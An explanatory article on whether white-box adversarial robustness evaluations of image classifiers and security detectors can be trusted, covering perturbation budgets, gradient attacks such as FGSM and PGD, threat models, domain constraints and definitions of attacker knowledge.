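# Whether white-box robustness evaluations can be trusted when attacker and defender both know the full system

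## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, but the same concern applies to spam filters, malware detectors and any other system whose mistakes someone could profit from. A white-box robustness evaluation measures how often a model still answers correctly when the attacker knows how it works, including its defences. These measurements have often been unreliable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) found in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most defences proposed in the field's early years had been tested incorrectly or incompletely, as other researchers soon showed.

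### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

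A loss function L measures how wrong the network is on an input x whose correct class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is close to zero when this probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Training lowers the loss using a gradient, a list of slopes that measure how fast the loss changes with a small change in each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the slopes with respect to the input. This gives 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value in the picture, which show whether to raise or lower each value to make the network's answer worse. Anyone who has the weights can do this with about as much computation as one training step on the same picture.

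In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched this way for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were usually too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Heavy random noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

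### Budgets and the two accuracies

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. Evaluators therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance. The two most common measures are ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

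The most common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 steps each, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, and it limits the combined change across all values. An attacker can use it all on one colour value and shift that value by half its range, or spread it evenly and shift every value by a little over 2 steps out of 255. Both budgets are meant to keep the change small enough that the image's true label stays the same. The distance measure and the budget are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows.

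An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Under a budget ε, it counts only if the alteration stays within ε. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every allowed change.

Carlini and colleagues give the general form of the quantity behind this, the expected worst-case loss:

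E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], the maximum running over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, D is the distance and E is the average over inputs x with their correct labels y. The formula averages, over all inputs, the highest loss that any permitted alteration x′ can produce. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the error rate under the worst permitted change, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that rate. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope to follow, so attackers maximise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy and hope that a high loss also means a wrong label.

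On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended models, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

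x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here, ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the input. Only the sign of each component matters, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each input value separately, and changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another.

A simple classifier illustrates the method. It takes any three numbers as input, multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 1) and adds the results to get a score. It returns the positive class if the score is above 0. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) scores 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, so the classifier labels it positive, which we assume is correct. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third numbers, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight.

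| ℓ∞ budget | Worst input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 1.1 | positive |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.1 | positive |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5, 0.0) | −0.1 | negative |

The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 4 here. The label flips once ε passes 1.1 / 4 = 0.275. For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget lowers the score further, so the input is provably safe at ε = 0.25.

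The same arithmetic explains why high-dimensional inputs are fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the largest possible shift in the score grows with the number of input values, even though the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. With 3,072 inputs and weights of the same average size as in the example, a budget of 8/255 moves the score by about 128. The clean score also has more terms, but they partly cancel, while the attacker's changes all move the score in the same direction.

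A deep network is not linear, and its slopes change as the input moves. One large step along the slopes at the starting point may overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
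3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has strayed further than ε from where it began, pull it back to the limit. For images, also keep it within the valid range of colours.
5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, each step is xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ), where Π is the pulling back, called projection. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, not just its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε. Evaluators often run the attack several times from different random starts and count an input as broken if any run succeeds. On the three-number classifier, the extra steps and restarts don't improve the attack, because the slopes never change and PGD ends in the same corner that the single step reaches.

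On real networks it buys a good deal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one defended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with attacks of rising strength:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| none | 87.3% |
| one gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Their network for handwritten digits kept 93.2% against 40 steps from one random start and 89.3% against 100 steps from twenty.

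An attacker without the target's weights can build adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because networks share many of their weaknesses. It is usually less effective than an attack that uses the target's own weights. When Mądry and colleagues ran the 7-step attack on a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network, the original classified 64.2% of the resulting examples correctly, compared with 50.0% when the attack used the original's weights.

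### Training against the attack

The defence that Mądry and colleagues were testing follows from the worst-case loss almost directly. If that is the quantity a defender cares about, the defender can train the weights θ to make it small:

min over θ of E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], the maximum running over all changes δ within the budget

Adversarial training is a min-max problem in which the attacker alters the inputs to maximise the loss and the defender chooses weights to minimise that maximum. For each batch of training pictures, the defender runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the pictures with the altered versions and adjusts the weights to classify those correctly. By Danskin's theorem, this procedure moves the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attacker's maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for these networks,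 but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss, as estimated by PGD, still falls steadily during training.

A weak inner attack undermines adversarial training and can also make evaluation misleading. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, a network trained only on one-step examples learns to handle just those examples and shows no robustness to PGD. Such a network would look like a strong defence if it were tested with the attack used in its training.

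Adversarial training with PGD has held up much better, and variants of it lead the RobustBench leaderboard. The top CIFAR-10 network there has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 defended networks from that leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the defended networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average.

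### Why an attack can only bound robust accuracy from above

Suppose an evaluator runs PGD on 1,000 test pictures and the network still labels 600 of them correctly. The other 400 are proven failures, because for each one the evaluator has a version within the perturbation budget that the network mislabels. The 600 are less certain, because PGD may have missed adversarial examples that exist. Each picture for which it did is wrongly counted as robust, so true robust accuracy on the test set is at most 60% and could be as low as 0%.

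The three-number classifier has an adversarial example at a budget of 0.3, but the changes that flip the label fill only a pyramid with edges of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, or one part in 2,592 of the permitted cube's volume. An evaluator who tries 1,000 random changes has about a 68% chance of missing it. At a budget of 0.25 no adversarial example exists, so all 1,000 tries fail, and the test report would be the same as for a missed example at 0.3. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states more generally that, under random sampling, there are always cases in which an unsafe model passes the test with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. On this account, the usual inference mistakes a failed search for a proof that holds for every input. PGD is a far better search than random guessing, but a run that finds nothing still does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

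For most networks, nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly. The *RobustBench* paper (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays practical in general as networks grow. Verification methods can instead prove, input by input, that no change within the budget alters the label. The share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The share that no attack has broken is an upper bound.

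Accuracy under attack and proved accuracy sometimes match. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small digit classifier that keeps 84.5% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, and proves the same figure, which settles the network's robust accuracy on those test images at that budget. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks kept 63.5% under PGD, but the best proof reached only 49%, so whether the network is robust on the other 14.5% of images is unknown. The RobustBench leaderboard also has a CIFAR-10 network with a small gap at 8/255, with 32.24% proved and 32.64% under attack, but it was built for verification and its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leaderboard lists no proofs for its top-ranked networks, so their robust accuracy figures rest on attacks alone.

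A robustness evaluation is only as reliable as its attacks, and many published evaluations have overstated robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a fixed set of four attacks on 49 defended models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally published in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One network kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack in the set and 0.00% against the second. Even strong attacks can miss inputs that another attack breaks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares GRS and sAA, two attacks that may change only a few pixels. Over a group of CIFAR-10 models, GRS broke 455 inputs that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed, so either attack alone would have overstated robustness.

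Newer defences can also be overestimated. MeanSparse, published in 2024, adds a component to the network that now leads the RobustBench table. The benchmark's standard attacks gave the combination a score of 75.28%, apparently 1.6 points better than the network alone, and Bunzel still lists it as the most robust model at that figure. Attacks that accounted for the new component lowered the same model's score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. That 73.71% may also be too high, because, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out about all such estimates, a stronger, undiscovered attack may exist.

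White-box access lets an attacker search well for adversarial examples, but it does not guarantee that the evaluator, who is often also the defence's inventor, will do so. Defenders can also study known attacks and build a model on which those attacks fail, whether or not adversarial examples exist. When both sides know the full system, under what conditions is a failed attack evidence that the model is robust?

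## What a threat model states and why the result depends on it

A failed attack is evidence only about the kind of attacker the evaluator assumed. A threat model states that attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box test gives the attacker full knowledge of the system, but the evaluator still has to choose the goals and capabilities.

### Goals

Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, distinguish two goals. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants one particular wrong label. If a CIFAR-10 picture shows a cat, the first attacker can aim for nine labels and the second for only one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a model's robust accuracy can't be lower against targeted attackers than against untargeted ones, and an evaluation that uses only targeted attacks tends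 to overstate the defence's robustness. To calculate attack success rates, Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of images the model first got right, but targeted successes by the number of all images.

Some attackers benefit from only one kind of error. A malware author, for example, gains when a detector passes a malicious program as harmless, but not when it flags a harmless program as malicious. Carlini and colleagues point out that the detector's defender may only care about the first kind of error.

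### Capabilities

For images, the usual limit on the attacker is a perturbation budget. Other attackers face quite different limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a realistic example of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could notice | none found |
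| A given input with any changes that keep its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks ordinary to an onlooker | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | spam, malware |
| Anything at all | a fake face held up to a stolen phone |

Malware attackers work under very different constraints from attackers who make small changes to an image's pixels. The altered program may differ from the original as much as its author likes, but it must still run and do its damage. A detector usually reads a list of features extracted from the program, such as the functions it calls, rather than the program itself. An attacker with the detector's weights can compute which features to change, but there is no general way to turn the changed list back into a program. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls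 this the inverse mapping problem. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), this problem makes standard white-box attacks such as the fast gradient sign method impossible on the program files themselves.

Attackers therefore edit the program and observe how its features change. The evaluator then has to check that the edited program still works, since a program that crashes is not a threat. *Tarallo* (2025) reports an experiment in which original and altered malware were run five times each in an isolated environment. The original behaviour was intact in 89% of cases, and some of the remaining differences may have been chance variation between runs. For Android apps, *DroidBreaker* (2026) disputes the impression left by earlier work that altering malware without breaking it is a solved problem.

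### Why a claim needs stated limits

Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it, and that a defence without a threat model often fails this requirement. Suppose the designers of a defence say only that it is "robust to adversarial examples". If they mean robust to every attacker, the claim is false, because an attacker without limits can tamper with the model's weights, and no classifier withstands that. If they have some limit in mind but don't state it, they can move it after seeing an adversarial example by saying that the change was too large or of the wrong kind, so no experiment can contradict the claim.

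A complete claim might be that the model correctly labels at least 60% of CIFAR-10 test images under every change of ℓ2 size 0.5 or less, against an attacker who wants any wrong label and knows the weights and the defence. Anyone can refute this by finding permitted changes that make the model mislabel more than 40% of the images, including those it mislabels without any change.

An attack refutes a defence's claim only if it stays within the limits stated in that claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attacker who defeats it with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 has not broken it, though the result is useful because it shows that the defence may have little practical value. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 produces an ℓ2 change of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, which is more than three times the stated limit. Every classifier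 fails if the changes are large enough, so if such results counted as breaks, every defence would be broken and the term would no longer separate good defences from bad ones.

### One classifier, two distances

The three-number classifier, with weights (2, −1, 1), gives the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) a score of 1.1. It keeps the right label at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 but fails at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The best ℓ2 attack moves the input directly against the weights, which lowers the score by ε times the weights' ℓ2 length, √(2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.45. At ε = 0.5, the score falls by about 1.22 to −0.12, and the label flips. The attacker's input is roughly (0.09, 0.40, 0.10). Its first number has moved by 0.41, more than the ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 allows.

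In this comparison the ℓ2 attacker is simply the stronger of the two. Even the largest change that the ℓ∞ budget allows has an ℓ2 size of only 0.25 × √3 ≈ 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget allows it too. But the choice of distance can also reverse the order of two models. Take a second classifier that multiplies the first number by 3, subtracts 0.4 and ignores the other two numbers. It gives the same input the same score, 1.1. The label flips once the budget passes these values:

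| Classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| weights (2, −1, 1) | 0.275 | 0.449 |
| weights (3, 0, 0), minus 0.4 | 0.367 | 0.367 |

The second classifier is more robust under ℓ∞ and less robust under ℓ2. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every number by the full amount allowed, which hurts a classifier that uses all of them, while a classifier that depends on one number is vulnerable to an ℓ2 attacker, who can put the entire allowed change into that number.

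### Rankings of real models

Trained networks change places in the same way. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, under several distances. One of these was ℓ1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Here is the accuracy that three of the CIFAR-10 networks kept, each adversarially trained under a different distance:

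| Distance used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |

Each network ranks first under the distance it was trained on. The last two networks share a design, so the difference between them comes mainly from training. Some of the protection carries over to other distances. Dong and colleagues had found that networks trained under ℓ∞ also resist ℓ2 attacks, and the last row shows the same pattern. But that network has almost no protection against an ℓ1 attacker, which a reader could not have predicted from its ℓ∞ score.

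The result also depends on the size of the budget. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models, including the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, which uses a variant of adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), under a many-step attack close to PGD, TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy and the PGD-trained network 48.3%. TRADES still led at 0.05 but trailed at 0.15. A budget of 0.15 lets every colour value move by 38 steps out of 255, a change large enough that a defender may reasonably not care which network is more accurate there. But an evaluation that reports accuracy only at 8/255 would miss the reversal.

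Scionis and colleagues found the same instability among newer models. When the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. When the ℓ∞ budget varied, all 10 ImageNet networks moved at least two places. They observed only one pair of models swap places above the usual ℓ∞ budget, so most of the changes in the ℓ∞ ranking seem to happen at smaller budgets.

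The ranking of defences also changes with the type of attack. One defence in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. Against the white-box attack, RSE kept 23.5% accuracy and the PGD-trained network kept 48.3%. Against NES, which estimates the gradient using only the model's output probabilities, RSE kept 79.7% and the PGD-trained network 65.5%. SPSA, a similar attack, left them at 78.7% and 61.1%. Dong and colleagues think the noise makes the gradient estimates useless. But NATTACK, which also uses only outputs, brought both networks down to 48.6%. An evaluator who had tried only NES and SPSA would have overestimated how well RSE resists attackers who see only its outputs.

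A different distance or budget changes the true robust accuracy, whereas a stronger attack changes only the estimate of it. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a vision model's estimated robust accuracy was 60.1% under 10-step PGD and 8.4% under 200 steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar shift across a collection of models, whose average robustness score fell from 0.2 to 0.04 under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. The model rankings with and without AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order.

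In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues ranked attacks instead of models. They split eight known attacks into components, such as the loss, the distance and the rule for taking steps, and recombined these into 576 attacks. On each of seven datasets, they plotted the model's accuracy against the attack's budget. They ranked each attack by how far its curve lay above the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 reached at each budget. No single attack was best across all budgets.

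The attack rankings were fairly consistent across threat models that used the same distance, but not across those that used different distances. They agreed least between ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values the attacker changes. Adversarial training also disrupted the rankings. Under one ℓ2 threat model, the ten best attacks on an ordinary digit classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained version. An evaluator who chooses an attack because it worked well against undefended networks may end up with one of the weakest available.

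### Do small budgets describe any real attacker?

Gilmer and colleagues object to testing robustness only against small changes to an image, at least when researchers present it as security work. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly, but they could not find a real system whose attackers have to work that way. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a malware author can rewrite the program from scratch. The distances used to measure image changes also match human perception poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of these measures.

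In the simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues describe, the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Most defences make this attack easier because they lower clean accuracy. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, took a different view in the paper itself, arguing that designers should weigh errors on clean and attacked inputs by how often they expect attacks. By a rough calculation from RobustBench figures, the top defended CIFAR-10 network is more accurate overall than the leaderboard's ordinary network once attackers supply about 1.5% of the inputs. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 points lower, but its accuracy under attack is up to 73.71%, while the ordinary network's is zero. This calculation holds only if attackers keep their changes within 8/255, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that they will.

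Gilmer and colleagues also tested the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They ignored the limit and altered only the background of each image, so that a person could still read the digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a random line across the image, without any knowledge of the weights, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The changes were far outside the stated limit, so neither result breaks the defence in the sense of the previous pages, but both show that the limit covers little of what a real attacker might try.

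Carlini and colleagues, Goodfellow again among them, concede most of this, including that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attackers. But they argue that a model that fails against small changes will "almost certainly" fail in more realistic settings too. On this view, the small-change test is a minimum requirement, and its precision makes it suitable for careful work.

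A defence that fails against a small-budget attacker will also fail against a real attacker who can do everything the small-budget attacker can and knows as much about the model. For example, an attacker who may alter a picture in any way that keeps it recognisable may also alter it by 8/255. But some real attackers cannot make small arbitrary changes at all, so this does not apply to them.

### A case where the small changes are impossible

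Network traffic is one such case. A record of a connection lists features such as its protocol and flags, and certain flags exist only under the protocol TCP. PGD does not enforce this rule, so it may well add TCP flags to a connection that uses another protocol, UDP, producing traffic that no attacker could send.

The three-number classifier fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, where the attack lowers the score by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Suppose some rule of the domain fixes the second number. An attacker can then lower the score by at most 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 within the budget, which leaves it at 0.2, so the label doesn't change. The classifier fails the small-budget test even though no attacker who is bound by the rule could defeat it within that budget. An attacker with no limit on the size of the changes, like the malware author, can still succeed by moving the first number by 0.6, but this can't be inferred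 from the PGD result.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how often adversarial examples break the rules of their domain in a network intrusion detector and a phishing website detector. They used an algorithm to learn these rules from data, 5,330 for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from PGD broke the rules. They then tried to repair these examples with a limited number of further changes, and counted those they couldn't repair as correctly classified. Many of the repaired examples no longer fooled the model, and accuracy rose by as much as 34%. The learned rules may exclude some legitimate inputs that were missing from the data, so these figures could overstate the protection. Even so, a real attacker could not have exploited much of the weakness that PGD found.

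The models are still vulnerable to attacks that obey the rules. The same researchers built an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, and the researchers could repair almost all of those. With PGD, nearly 60% broke the rules. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, 2020) reports misclassification rates above 95% in domains with such rules, about the same as for images, and successful attacks even when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on models that classify rows of a database, also finds many adversarial examples that obey the rules, and it succeeds more often than PGD when only such examples count.

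The reply of Carlini and colleagues is right about these domains, but the inference behind it doesn't hold there. The models are weak against realistic attackers. Showing this required building an attack that follows the rules, because the PGD examples alone could not settle it.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested the connection in another way. If unrealistic and realistic attacks exploit the same weaknesses, training a model on unrealistic examples should protect it against realistic ones. This worked for a detector of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It helped text classifiers only a little, and it didn't help a malware detector at all, even with more examples. In the malware case, the unrealistic attacks had changed the features in different directions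 from the realistic attack, and by smaller amounts. Evaluators would have learned little about that detector's resistance to an actual malware author from a PGD test, whether it passed or failed. They still have a strong reason to prefer PGD, because it needed 0.002 seconds per malware example, while the attack that edits working programs needed 45.

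## What it means for the attacker to know the full system

A threat model also states what the attacker knows. "White-box" suggests that the attacker knows everything, but papers differ on what that includes, and whether a defence appears to work can depend on the definition used.

### What there is to know

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what a defender might reveal or hide, instead of redefining the usual labels. The items are the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), its weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any random values the system uses at test time, and query access, which lets the attacker send inputs and see outputs. The type of output also matters, since a score for every class reveals more than a single label.

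*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) treats knowledge of the defence as a separate category of attacker knowledge. An attacker may know the defence completely, know the method but not its settings, or know only that the defence is one of several candidates.

Three common types of attacker differ as follows. The grey-box column follows the typical case in Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*.

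| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | known | known | hidden |
| Weights | known | hidden | hidden |
| Training algorithm | known | known | hidden |
| Training data | papers differ | hidden, but the attacker has similar data | hidden |
| Defence | known | not specified | hidden |
| Test-time random values | distribution only | not specified | hidden |
| Queries | unlimited, on the attacker's own copy | sometimes | sometimes |
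| Output seen | everything the model computes | labels | scores or labels |

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data showed animals. Malware authors need at least a rough idea of which features the detector uses. If the detector analyzes a program's behavior as it runs, inserting code that never runs will not change the detector's output.

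Black-box attackers also differ a good deal. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya and Hong, 2023) sorts them by how detailed the model's output is, whether they can send queries, and the amount and quality of their extra data. Athalye and colleagues think any compelling threat model should grant at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, which is already more than the last column allows.

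### One label, several attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found that published papers give conflicting definitions of white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. Shan and colleagues call an attacker who has the architecture and weights but not the training data white-box, while Hui and colleagues call nearly the same attacker grey-box. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses grey-box for an attacker who lacks the target's weights but has similar training data and a model built from it. An earlier paper by Suya and colleagues calls such an attacker black-box.

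It is also unclear what the "box" in "white-box" contains. Most papers mean the model, but an attacker faces a whole system, which may resize or filter an input before the model receives it. Someone who knows every weight but nothing about these steps has only limited knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that papers drop the "box" terms and state whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero.

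For judging defences, the most important case is an attacker who knows the model completely but doesn't know that it has a defence. This attacker has at least four names:

- "grey-box" in Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*
- "black-box" in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022)
- "zero-knowledge" in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017)
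- "defence-unaware" in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017)

A defence-unaware attacker runs PGD on the undefended model and submits the result to the defended one, whereas a full white-box attacker includes the defence when computing the attack.

Guo and colleagues tried to remove adversarial changes by transforming each picture before classifying it. One method, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Their strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet at the smallest perturbation budget they considered. Athalye and colleagues then attacked these defences at the same budget with full knowledge of the transformations, and accuracy fell to 0%. They add that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works, but a defender would then have to keep the method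 secret.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, because resisting them is a bare minimum and does not suggest resistance to any other attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* included such an attacker only to show that some defences fail even against it. Carlini and Wagner, who wrote that paper, now regret not making this purpose explicit and ask others not to cite it in support of that threat model.

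### The argument for white-box testing

The case for testing against a full white-box attacker starts from the premise that system designs leak. A system should therefore stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, a requirement security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle, after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Carlini and colleagues apply it to defences against adversarial examples because they consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even in a black-box threat model.

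The next premise is that a white-box attacker can do whatever a black-box attacker can. The white-box attacker can run the same inputs on a private copy of the target, as often as needed and without anyone noticing. To make this precise, Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that one piece of information dominates another if the second can be computed efficiently from the first. Weights dominate scores, because running the model produces the scores. Scores dominate labels, because the label is the class with the highest score. But an attacker with the training data and no queries can't simulate one with queries and no data, or the reverse, so attackers between the two extremes can't all be ranked from weak to strong.

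The conclusion follows if both attackers have the same goal and the same budget. Let W be the set of all strategies open to the white-box attacker and B the set open to the black-box attacker, and let A(s) be the accuracy that the model keeps against strategy s. Every strategy in B is also in W, so

min of A(s) over W ≤ min of A(s) over B

A white-box attacker can use every strategy available to a black-box attacker, plus others. A model that keeps 60% accuracy against all white-box attacks therefore keeps at least 60% against all black-box attacks, but the reverse doesn't hold.

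This reasoning applies to attackers, but an evaluator runs particular algorithms. PGD is one strategy in W, so a model's accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on its minimum accuracy over W. The minimum over B may also be lower than the accuracy under PGD, so high accuracy under PGD doesn't establish white-box or black-box robustness.

Suppose the defender of the three-number classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) makes it output only 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The output is now flat everywhere except at the boundary between the classes, so all the slopes at the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) are zero. PGD started there never moves, and it finds no adversarial input at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A black-box attacker who moves each number up or down by the full 0.3 has only eight combinations to try, and one of them, (0.2, 0.5, 0.0), flips the label. A white-box attacker could do the same, but an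 evaluator who ran only PGD would miss it.

In the talk *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, IBM researcher Eykholt argues that defences designed against white-box attacks usually fail against a black-box attacker because they only make adversarial examples harder to find, and that evaluators should therefore concentrate on black-box attacks. Such failures are a good reason to add black-box attacks to a white-box evaluation, but a weaker reason to give up gradients, which make the search for adversarial examples far more efficient wherever they work.

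### Which secrets a defender may keep

Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to withhold some information. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret in a defence legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

An encryption key meets both conditions. Its owner can generate a new one immediately, and if the cipher is sound, an attacker can't work out the key from encrypted messages.

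A defence can also use private randomness when the attacker knows the full system. The defender draws random values after the attacker has committed to an input, for example to decide how to crop the picture, and the attacker knows only the distribution they come from. The system draws new values for every input, so learning the values used for one picture doesn't help with the next. The attacker has to find an input that fools the model for most of the values the system might draw. This is often possible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' defence to 0%, even though some of its transformations were random and the attackers never saw the values in advance.

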